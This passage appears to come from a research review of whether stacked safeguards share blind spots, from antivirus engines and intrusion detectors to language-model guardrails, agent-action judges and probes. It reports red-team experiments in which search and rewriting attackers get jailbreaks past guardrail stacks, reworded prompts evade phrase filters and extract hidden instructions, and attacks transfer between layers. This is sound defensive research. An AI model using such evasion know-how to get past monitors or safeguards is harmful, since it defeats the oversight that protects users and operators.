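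Cukier and colleagues also found that engines sometimes stopped detecting files they had caught earlier. One product, Comodo, did so with 139 samples. The vendor may have deleted signatures that caused false alarms or replaced many narrow signatures with a few general ones. Guardrail operators have the same problem when a supplier updates a model, since a joint miss rate measured last month may no longer apply.

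### Engines that learn from the same files

VirusTotal passes every file it receives to all participating vendors. Bishop and colleagues warn that this improves detection across engines, so submitting a sample can change later results. Their system submitted every sample, so there was no unsubmitted group for comparison, and some of the improvement over the 30 days may come from the study itself.

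Sharing probably also makes the engines more alike. Once a file is in circulation, every vendor can write a signature for it, so the files still missed are likely to be ones that no vendor has yet seen or managed to analyse. Measuring this effect would require comparing joint misses on shared files with joint misses on similar files that only some vendors had received, which the antivirus studies did not do.

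Products from the same company may also miss the same submissions. The 42 products that Cukier and colleagues tested include two from McAfee and two from Trend Micro. One McAfee product missed 0.01% of submissions and the other 0.22%, so products from the same company can perform differently. But the weaker product could still miss everything the stronger one misses, so an operator who bought both for diversity would have to check whether their misses overlap.

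The engines on VirusTotal may also differ from the products people install. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) compared both versions from nine vendors and found that in most cases the VirusTotal version detected more than the full commercial product.

### Intrusion detectors with different rules

Outsiders can't see how antivirus engines work, but researchers can read the rules of an open-source intrusion detector. Asad and Gashi (2022), in *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems*, compared Snort and Suricata, two of the most widely used. Both inspect network traffic for known patterns and for connections from blacklisted addresses. From May to October 2017, Asad and Gashi checked for new versions of the rules and blacklists every 15 minutes.

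The two systems' blacklists contained 177,504 different addresses over the period, and only 3,991 of them, or 2.2%, appeared on both. The systems also had thousands of rules that search for particular content in a message, but on a typical day only about 100 of them searched for the same content. That figure may understate the similarity, because two rules can catch the same attack by looking for different parts of it.

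These figures compare what the two systems flag, but a stack's joint miss rate depends on what both let through, so the figures are not enough to conclude that the systems make an excellent pair. Suppose there were a million malicious addresses, including every address on either list. Snort's list would miss 95% of them, Suricata's would miss 86%, and the pair would miss 82%. The correlation between their misses (φ) would be about −0.03, so by that measure they would be slightly better than independent. They would still be nearly useless, because both lists are short compared with the number of attackers.

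Snort distributes the same rules through two products that look separate. Paying subscribers receive new rules immediately, and registered users receive them about 30 days later, so running both sets would add almost nothing to the paid one.

Other intrusion detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Detectors that use different algorithms can still miss the same anomalies, although the intuition behind combining them, as Tan and Maxion (2005) describe it in *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance*, is that each covers a different part of the range of possible anomalies. Suppose two detectors both examine a program's requests to the operating system six at a time. If an attack is unusual only over seven requests, and every run of six within it also occurs in normal use, neither detector will flag it. The designer would do better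 to change how many requests one detector examines at a time than to add a third algorithm that also examines six.

Unlike the antivirus work, Algaith's study of intrusion detectors included harmless traffic, so it could measure false alarms. It covered nine deployments, which form 36 pairs, on three web applications. Pairs whose two detectors worked in different ways detected considerably more attacks. Their false-alarm rates rose by less than their detection rates, but when attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can produce most of the new alarms. Algaith also tested rules chosen to minimise the total loss from misses and false alarms, which could reduce that loss significantly compared with the any-flag rule, the all-flag rule or a majority vote.

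### From a fixed sample to a searching attacker

These studies measured real gains, which came from detectors that differed on the inputs in the sample. How far the numbers apply to new inputs depends on the size of the sample. Bishop and colleagues note that 99.9999% of their 14-engine sets missed nothing, and treat this as a level of confidence in a set chosen at random from the 26 engines. They are right to limit the claim to their dataset, because testing millions of sets on the same files adds no information about other files.

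For new files, the number of distinct samples matters most. If none of n independent samples gets through, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 1,599 samples that is 0.19%, or about one in 530. This bound is too low, because some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads and the honeypots counted every rewritten copy as a new sample, so the effective number of independent samples was smaller than 1,599.

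An attacker who searches for a file that evades detection is a more serious problem than sampling error. The honeypots collected malware that attackers were spreading across the internet, and the researchers scanned it as they found it. An attacker targeting a particular pair of engines could choose the file in the collection that is hardest to detect. A file that escapes 14 of 26 engines gets past 28% of all pairs, and the attacker could keep altering it until it got past the rest. A fixed sample doesn't show how many alterations that would take.

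Testing altered samples on VirusTotal helps the defenders, because each attempt gives the new variant to every vendor. An attacker with private copies of the engines avoids this.

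## Whether language-model guardrails miss the same inputs, and whether shared training data is the cause

Many guardrails are language models, unlike most antivirus engines and intrusion detectors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may miss the same inputs even if they come from different companies.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested detectors for agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as by running computer commands. One bad command can delete a database, so operators check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a detector should block. Nobody rewrote the actions to get past a detector, so the results, like those for antivirus engines, describe a fixed sample.

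One detector was a layer of 174 hand-written rules, each searching the action's text for a pattern. The other four were general chat models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) that Yang prompted to act as judges. The judges did not see the actions' descriptions, because 126 of the 560 contained a word that revealed the answer.

| Pair of detectors | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
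|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge (Claude Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Opus judge missed 59 actions. The Haiku judge caught 30 of them, and the rule layer caught 52, although it was less accurate overall. The miss correlation (φ) between the two judges works out to 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the earlier worked example.

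### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, (p1·p2·…·pN)^(1/N), and n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the stack's actual joint miss rate. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. For the rule layer and the Opus judge, g is 0.119 and n is 2.06, slightly more than two because they missed slightly fewer actions together than expected if their misses were independent.

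If the layers' misses overlap as much as they can, the joint miss rate equals the strongest layer's, and n reaches its minimum:

n_min = ln(min p) / ln g

The minimum value of n is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. When this list is paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, the minimum is 1.87, so an n of 1.9 would not show that the two miss different actions. Yang therefore also reports where n falls on a scale from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (full independence).

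A stack can have a high n and still miss many harmful items. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful items have an n of exactly 2, but a quarter of the items get past both.

### What a fourth judge adds

A detector in this study could also send an action to a human for review. Yang counted the results twice, once with reviews as catches and once with reviews as misses. The table starts with the three Claude judges and shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions get past every detector.

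| Stack | Missed, if review counts as a miss | Missed, if review counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 26 |
| The same, plus GPT-5.5 | 19 | 5 |
| The same three, plus the rule layer | 4 | 4 |
| All five detectors | 2 | 2 |

On the stricter count, the rule layer caught 28 of the 32 actions that the Claude judges had missed, and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Yang repeated this comparison for every set of three judges. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of the actions the other three had missed, while the rule layer caught between 17 and 28. Together, the rule layer and a single judge missed 7 to 14 actions, depending on the judge, fewer than the 19 that all four judges missed.

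A detector's own miss rate poorly predicted what it would add to the other detectors. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules caught nothing that three judges had missed, because nearly all the actions they newly caught were already blocked by every judge. The crude list of 50 patterns, which was almost useless alone, caught two or three actions that each set of three judges had missed.

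Mixing vendors helped only a little. On the stricter count, pairs of Claude judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge to 1.34 to 1.44. Yang had no record of exactly how the GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected, so the difference may not be real. Yang did have full records for a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to only 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

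False alarms can follow a different pattern from misses. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge missed different actions, but each falsely flagged 17 of 246 harmless ones, and 6 of those were flagged by both. If their false alarms were independent, the two would share about one. The overlap slightly helps an operator who uses the any-flag rule, because the pair raises 28 false alarms instead of about 33. These numbers are small, and the other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

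### How far to trust the rule layer

The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections, but its developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. In the third, which covers cloud services, databases and similar systems that the rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 53%. A layer with that miss rate would still let through about half of what a judge misses, even if the two were fully independent.

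Hand-written patterns are also easy to avoid. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter with eight phrase patterns on simulated chatbots and had a language model reword the attacks. The share of attacks the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Limits on the number and size of requests kept working because they don't depend on wording. The rule layer's low correlation with the judges was measured on actions as originally written, so it may not hold when attackers reword them.

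Combining the three collections may also have made the rule layer look more independent than it is, because more than half of its misses came from the smallest collection, while the judges' misses were spread differently. The odds ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it with the odds when the rules catch it, and is 1 if the misses are independent. Across all the actions, it ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 for the four pairs. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, it ranged from 1.7 to 4.0. None of these four values differs reliably from 1, but all are above it, which weakly suggests shared misses.

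Yang acknowledges that the study did not establish independence. Before collecting new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang decided to accept independence only if the data showed that the odds ratio was between 0.5 and 2. No pair met this criterion after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with odds ratios from 0.31 to 10. The study found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

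A further test used 558 dangerous code snippets from another research team. Every detector missed most of them. The rule layer missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 on the stricter count. On Yang's scale, where 0 is full overlap and 1 is independence, pairing the rule layer with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairing two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer was still a better complement to a judge than a second judge was, but its misses were only about halfway to being independent of the judge's.

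Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other detector did. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those reviews counted as catches, which made it the best judge, and 9.8% if they didn't, which made it an ordinary one. Counting them as catches is right if someone reviews the actions in time. If nobody does, the stack gains nothing when the judge refers hard cases to a human.

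Another problem was that an older version of Claude Opus answered in 50 of 112 batches instead of the one Yang had requested. The version can matter a lot, since Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. But when Yang repeated the study with fixed versions, the judges still missed many of the same actions, and the rules mostly missed different ones. This pattern therefore seems more reliable than any single miss rate.

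All of Yang's judges were general chat models. Guard models might share fewer misses because each has its own fine-tuning, or more because they were trained on the same examples.

### How guardrails come to resemble one another

Guard models can share a training dataset, a base model, a labelling model or a policy. If two developers fine-tune on the same public safety dataset, neither detector learns about attacks that the dataset leaves out. Two detectors built on the same base model may both fail on a language or a code that the base model handles poorly. Developers also use large language models to label training examples. If two developers use the same one, both detectors are trained on its mistakes, and a test set labelled by that model will not reveal them.

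If two detectors share a policy that doesn't mention some kind of harm, both will let that harm through even if they follow the policy perfectly, so better training on the same policy would not help. An operator with a broader policy would call this a miss, but the detectors' developers would not.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a similar list of causes for machine learning in general: similar datasets, overlapping input features and a common foundation model. Detectors that read the same prompt have overlapping inputs by design.

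Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the developers of the base models GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as training data. The developers of GPT, Llama and PaLM also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Two guard models built on different models from this list therefore share some training data, even if their developers fine-tuned them on separate safety datasets.

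An operator comparing fine-tuning data should check more than the dataset names, because a new dataset may include examples from an older one. Knowing how much two datasets overlap still wouldn't give the joint miss rate.

Guard models share some weaknesses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several of them on one large dataset and found that they were usually right when they flagged text but often missed harmful text, especially in borderline cases. Most were also easier to attack on less severe kinds of harm. These similarities make joint misses likely, but *Poly-Guard* compares the models' overall performance, and two models with the same miss rate can miss different items.

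The attack results in *Poly-Guard* give a rough minimum for how often an attacker could get the same harmful example past two guard models. The tests used examples that five guard models had all flagged. Adding adversarial text got more than 90% of attacks past Granite Guardian and more than 60% past Aegis Defensive. Because 90% and 60% of the same examples must overlap on at least 50%, an attacker could get past both models on about half the examples or more, though perhaps only with a different version of the text for each.

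### Correlated errors across language models

Researchers have much more data on general language models than on guardrails, and many people use these models to check other models' work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

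These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from a joint miss rate. A detector that misses a harmful item has only one wrong answer available, so two detectors always agree when both miss, even if their misses are independent. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would sometimes choose the same one.

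Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. Models that shared neither therefore still had most of the agreement above chance. Accuracy was a stronger predictor. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 2.2 points higher if the models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The analysis didn't measure training data, so it can't show whether accurate models agree because they learned from the same sources.

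A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Whatever the explanation, an operator who bought both models for diversity because they came from different companies would have expected their errors to differ much more.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure closer to φ. It starts from error consistency:

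k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two detectors with equal miss rates, k is the same as φ. Goel and colleagues extend it to multiple-choice questions by taking into account which answers the models choose and how confident they are. A value of 0 still means no more agreement than between independent models.

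In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If the same holds for detectors, replacing two layers with more accurate ones will reduce the number of inputs each layer misses, but a larger share of those inputs will be missed by both.

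The trend was steeper for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Goel and colleagues suspect that similar fine-tuning data is the reason. In a small comparison that fits this explanation, the similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model rose from 0.04 before instruction tuning to 0.17 after it, and between Falcon and Mistral it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. But instruction tuning changes a model's task and style of answer as well as its data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Guard models are fine-tuned too, so they could also become more similar to each other.

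Goel and colleagues also suggest that architecture matters less than training data, but their evidence is mixed and comes from few models. They compared two Falcon models, one a transformer, the usual design, and the other using a newer design called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, these two had a similarity score of 0.06, higher than the Falcon transformer's scores with the Llama and Mistral transformers. After tuning, the two Falcon models scored 0.11, lower than the 0.16 and 0.17 for transformers from different companies.

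Work on panels of judges gives figures that are easier to compare with Yang's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By Yang's measure, the nine judges were worth about 2.6 independent layers.

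Kohli uses a different formula, because the judges voted:

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.391, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates, barely helped. An operator with one clearly better judge may therefore lose accuracy by letting the others outvote it.

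Some very high correlations in this literature need careful interpretation because every model's error is measured against the same outcome or human rating. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But a forecasting error is the forecast minus what happened, so a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues face a similar problem in a test where models rated job applicants and their errors were measured as differences from a human rating. If the human misjudged an applicant, that mistake enters every model's error. Both correlations would be well above zero even if the models had learned from completely different sources.

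### Experiments that vary what models share

To find out whether shared data causes shared errors, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, did this with small models that make predictions about people, using German credit records and US census data. In one version, all the models in a group learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same size, drawn from the same source. The main measure was

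H = P(all fail) / (p1·p2·…·pN)

which is 1 if failures are independent. For comparison, H is 4.7 for Yang's two judges.

Models trained on the same people's data usually failed together more often than models trained on different people's data. Each model's own error rate was almost the same in both cases, so an operator who tested the models one at a time would have seen no difference. The gap in joint failures closed as the samples grew, because two very large samples from one source are nearly interchangeable. In some runs there was no gap or it was reversed, partly because the number of items that every model gets wrong is small and fluctuates.

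The models in each group also predicted different things about a person, such as the size of a loan and whether it was a good one. Two guard models trained on the same dataset normally share its labels as well as its examples. The effect of sharing data could be larger for them, because they would also learn the same labelling mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues expected a shared base model to increase joint failures too, but the results were mixed. They built classifiers for photographs of celebrities, some based on the large image model CLIP and others trained from scratch. Those trained from scratch failed together the most. The researchers suspect that these classifiers had all learned quirks of the single photo dataset they were trained on, and that CLIP's broader training protected the others. So a shared base model could sometimes make joint misses rarer, if the alternative is to train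 every detector on the same narrow dataset.

For both images and text, joint failures were also more common when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its activations than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Probes on a protected model are also simple classifiers trained on an unchanged model's activations. Two probes on the same model are therefore probably more likely to miss the same inputs than two separately fine-tuned guard models, although this experiment did not involve harmful prompts.

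Using image models and small language models, Li and colleagues varied the overlap between two training sets from 0% to 100% while keeping the sets' size, the task and the architecture fixed. As the overlap grew, the two models' internal representations of the same inputs generally became more alike. In a separate experiment, two models were trained on the same pictures but learned to recognise different features, such as shape or colour. The models were more similar when their tasks had more in common. Sharing both data and task had the strongest effect.

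Two guard models that follow the same policy have nearly the same task, so the results from Li and colleagues suggest that they would develop somewhat similar internal representations even if trained on separate datasets. But models with similar representations can still disagree about which inputs are harmful, so this measure of similarity does not show how often both models miss the same harmful input.

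*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) counted the test examples that only one model of a pair classified correctly. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting point, and it grew as their training methods diverged, up to training on different datasets. This supports the advice to choose detectors with different training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared data, because a different dataset may also differ in size, quality and subject.

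These results all come from ordinary inputs, so they are uncertain evidence of transfer, which is when an input designed to fool one model also fools the other. An attacker saves effort only if the same prompt works on both safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that two safeguards can be vulnerable to the same harmful request but require different prompts, because wording natural enough to pass a filter for improbable text doesn't help against a classifier that classifies text by its meaning.

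### Shared data or shared difficulty

Inputs that are hard for every detector also produce joint misses, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. We can extend their model to separate the two causes. Let θ(x, D) be the chance that a detector trained on dataset D misses input x, and let θ̄(x) be the average of this chance over all the datasets a developer might have drawn from the same source. If p is the overall miss rate, two detectors trained on separate datasets both miss with probability

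P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ̄)

and two detectors trained on the same dataset with probability

P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ̄) + E[Var_D(θ)]

The term Var(θ̄) is the effect of difficulty. The last term measures how much the chance of missing an input depends on which dataset the developer drew, averaged over all inputs. It can't be negative, so sharing a dataset never reduces joint misses on average in this model. It shrinks as datasets grow, which fits what Bommasani and colleagues found.

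Suppose a fifth of harmful prompts concern rare topics, and each training set covers a random half of those topics. Detectors miss 82% of prompts on the rare topics their training set leaves out and 2% of other harmful prompts. Each detector then misses 10% of harmful prompts overall, whichever training set it has.

| Pair of detectors | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1.0% | 0 |
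| Separate training sets | 3.6% | 0.28 |
| Same training set | 6.8% | 0.64 |

The last pair's result is 5.8 percentage points above what independence would predict. Difficulty accounts for 2.6 of those points, or 44%, and the shared training set accounts for the rest. Measuring only that pair could not have separated the two effects.

Yang tried to estimate the share of excess joint misses due to difficulty. Yang gave each action a difficulty score, the fraction of other detectors that missed it, and checked how many joint misses remained among actions with similar scores. When the score came from the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how reviews counted. When the score also included the rule layer, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. Yang concludes that the data do not determine the share.

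If the judges share a blind spot because of their common training data, the other judges will also miss those actions, and the method will count them as difficult. More data of the same kind would not fix this. In the example above, a score based on enough detectors with the same training set would attribute the whole excess to difficulty, although the true share is 44%. Yang's figures could therefore overestimate difficulty that is unrelated to training.

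Kohli avoided this problem by counting items as difficult when the 100 human annotators disagreed on them. To see how much correlation this difficulty could produce, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement explained only about 15% of the correlation. Difficulty probably explains more than that, because some items are easy for people and hard for any language model. The task also differed from Yang's, so the true figure for guardrails may fall outside the range between the two estimates, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on who or what defines difficulty.

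*CorrectGuard* (2026) adds some evidence that guardrails' errors follow patterns. It describes models that predict from the input whether a guardrail's verdict is wrong. For three guardrails, the best of these models did better than trusting every verdict, even on a dataset they had not learned from. The improvement was smaller for the stronger guardrails. The patterns could come from difficult inputs, gaps in training data or both.

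Shared training data can't be the only cause of joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack whose trained layers, apart from two probes, had no training data in common, yet the layers' failures were correlated. For pairs without the guard model, the difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association. The contrast between Yang's rules and judges doesn't show that data is the cause either, because the rules not only had no training data but also work in a completely different way from a language model.

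The cause of shared misses affects which second layer would help an operator. If shared training data is the cause, a guard model of the same type trained on different data should catch many of the inputs the first one misses. If the inputs are hard for any model that reads text, the operator needs another kind of detector, such as one that limits what an agent may do.

An experiment could separate the causes of guard models missing the same inputs by training many pairs of models under three conditions. Both models in a pair would learn from the same examples in the first condition, from separate halves of one dataset in the second, and from datasets that different people collected independently in the third. Researchers would keep the base model, policy and amount of data the same, set thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates, and test every pair on new human-labelled prompts. The drop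 in joint misses from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of sharing examples, and the further drop in the third would measure the effect of sharing a source. Repeating the experiment with different base models would show how much the base model contributes, and trying attacks designed for one model of each pair on the other would measure how well attacks transfer.

The experiment with credit and census records comes closest to this design. It compared the first two conditions, but it used small models that predicted facts about people, and it did not include an attacker.

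## Experiments that attack the whole stack

Testing how a stack performs against an adaptive attacker requires attacking the stack itself. Researchers attacked stacked defenses for image classifiers in 2017, years before developers put stacks of guardrails around language models.

### Weak image defences in combination

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels very slightly. Researchers had proposed many defences by 2017, but most were weak. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and its defences. They measured the attacker's cost as distortion, which is how much the attacker had to change the image.

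Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had built separately, using the any-flag rule. The attacker needed an average distortion of 0.11 to fool the unprotected classifier and 0.18 to fool it while evading all three detectors. The increase was about 60%, but the distortion was still too small for a person to notice. They also checked how often an image built to pass one detector passed another.

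| Image built to pass | Also passes A | Also passes B | Also passes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | – | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | – | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | – |

Detector C added little, because an attacker who beat A or B nearly always beat C as well. A and B complemented each other better, but about half the images that got past one also got past the other.

Defences designed to work together did not do much better. Feature squeezing, one of these, compares the classifier's answer on an image with its answers on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. Its inventors had reported over 99% accuracy in one test, against attackers who ignored the defence. On handwritten digits, He and colleagues needed 23% more distortion to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs they needed less distortion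 to beat the combination (0.60) than to beat colour reduction alone (0.95). The combination makes its decision in a different way from colour reduction alone, so this result is consistent with the rule that an extra detector can't reduce the share of attacks caught.

*ATHENA* (2020) later argued that two or three image defences are too few to handle every kind of attacker, but that many varied defences can complement one another. Neither result transfers directly to chatbots, whose users normally can't inspect the detectors and can change their text much more freely than an attacker can change a photograph.

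### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed published a detailed test of this kind on language models in August 2026 and revised it in November. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that refuses relatively few harmful requests. They then repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is about the same size and age but refuses far more of them.

Two of the seven safeguards were filters, one for improbable text and one for odd sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Two were probes that read the model's activations, one early in its computation and the other about halfway through. The fifth was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The last two were a refusal prompt, which is an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and a scrambling safeguard, which gives the model several slightly altered copies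 of the prompt and follows the majority of its responses. These two don't flag anything, but an attack had to get past all seven safeguards, so together they worked under the any-flag rule. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless instructions.

The attackers tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, and each attack ran three times. The automated search attacker tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, while the rewriting attacker, a language model that revises its own prompts, tried 24. Each attacked one safeguard at a time. The results on Vicuna follow.

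| Safeguard in place | Success of the search attacker | Success of the rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% |
| Scrambling | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the search attacker. Scrambling helped slightly, and the guard model helped a lot.

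Alotaibi and Ahmed measure three quantities that people often confuse when they say two safeguards fail together. The first is whether the same requests succeed when an attacker works on each safeguard separately, possibly with different prompts. The second is whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. The formula for the joint miss rate uses the second quantity, so a researcher who has only attacked the safeguards separately can't use those results in it.

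### The same requests

For each safeguard, the researchers recorded which of the 100 requests the search attacker got answered. They then calculated φ for each pair of records. φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

To check this, they ran the same attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard. The runs differed only in the random choices made during the search. For the three pairs of control runs, the φ between their successes was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Of the 15 pairs being tested, ten were below this average and five were above it, the highest by only 0.026. The control values themselves differ by up to 0.094, so no pair measurably exceeded the control.

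Most of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between the requests. The researchers measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Once they accounted for it, the average φ across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a model in which each request has its own difficulty:

log-odds of success = α + u

where α depends on the safeguard and u on the request. The standard deviation of u came out at 2.73, so a request one standard deviation easier than another has about 15 times the odds of success. If difficulty were the only thing two safeguards shared, this model predicts a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

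This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separately written programs fail together. But it provides little evidence about whether effective safeguards miss the same attacks, because most of the safeguards tested hardly affected the attack. Comparing two safeguards that do nothing is like comparing two runs against the unprotected model, so φ should be about 0.62 regardless of how the safeguards are built.

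The pairs that include the guard model have φ between 0.01 and 0.11. With success rates as unequal as 3% and 72%, φ can't exceed about 0.11, so a low value here isn't evidence of diversity. The guard model's pair with the improbable-text filter is at that limit, which means the filter would have caught almost nothing that the guard model missed.

The comparison failed on Llama-2 because the search attacker succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The control values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too scattered to be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis is informative only where defences are weak. An operator with a good stack is therefore likely to learn the least from it.

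### The same prompt

To see whether the safeguards failed on the same prompts, the researchers ran every safeguard on the search attacker's 800 final prompts. These came from eight attacks on Vicuna, seven with a safeguard and one without, and each attack supplied 100 prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none, the odd-token filter blocked 7, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

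The correlation (φ) between the improbable-text filter and the early probe was exactly 1 because both let every prompt through unchanged, so the user always received the unprotected model's answer. This isn't evidence of a meaningful shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. If a safeguard's results match the unprotected model's, its correlation with other safeguards reflects its threshold rather than how it works.

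The same check shows that ranking layers by block rate can lead an operator to choose the wrong one. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The odd-token filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520 because many of those prompts would have worked.

Prompts developed against one safeguard also seemed to transfer very well to the others. Excluding the guard model, they succeeded 71.7% of the time against their intended safeguard and 69.5% against the rest. This high transfer rate mostly means that the attacker had nothing to adapt to, whereas in the image experiments it meant that detectors shared a weakness.

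The early probe had also largely learned to recognise topics rather than harm. It scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, but 0.87 at separating two collections of harmless text. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### The assembled stack

An operator who has tested each layer separately can predict the stack's performance by counting the requests that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with a direct attack on the assembled stack. The table gives the search attacker's success on Vicuna.

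| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Improbable-text and odd-token filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and scrambling | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Some did slightly worse, but within the margin of error of about five percentage points. The second layer in each pair used extra computation and may have caused more false refusals, but it added no measurable protection. The six-layer stack did better than its best layer alone, though by less than the separate tests suggested.

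With all seven layers, the attacker succeeded 7 times in 300 attempts, compared with 9 times against the guard model alone. The difference is not statistically significant. The guard model decided the outcome and left very little for the other six layers to improve.

When an attacker must get past every layer with the same prompt, as here, each layer can multiply the number of tries needed. But a layer does so only if it stops some of the tries, and most of these layers stopped almost none of this attacker's.

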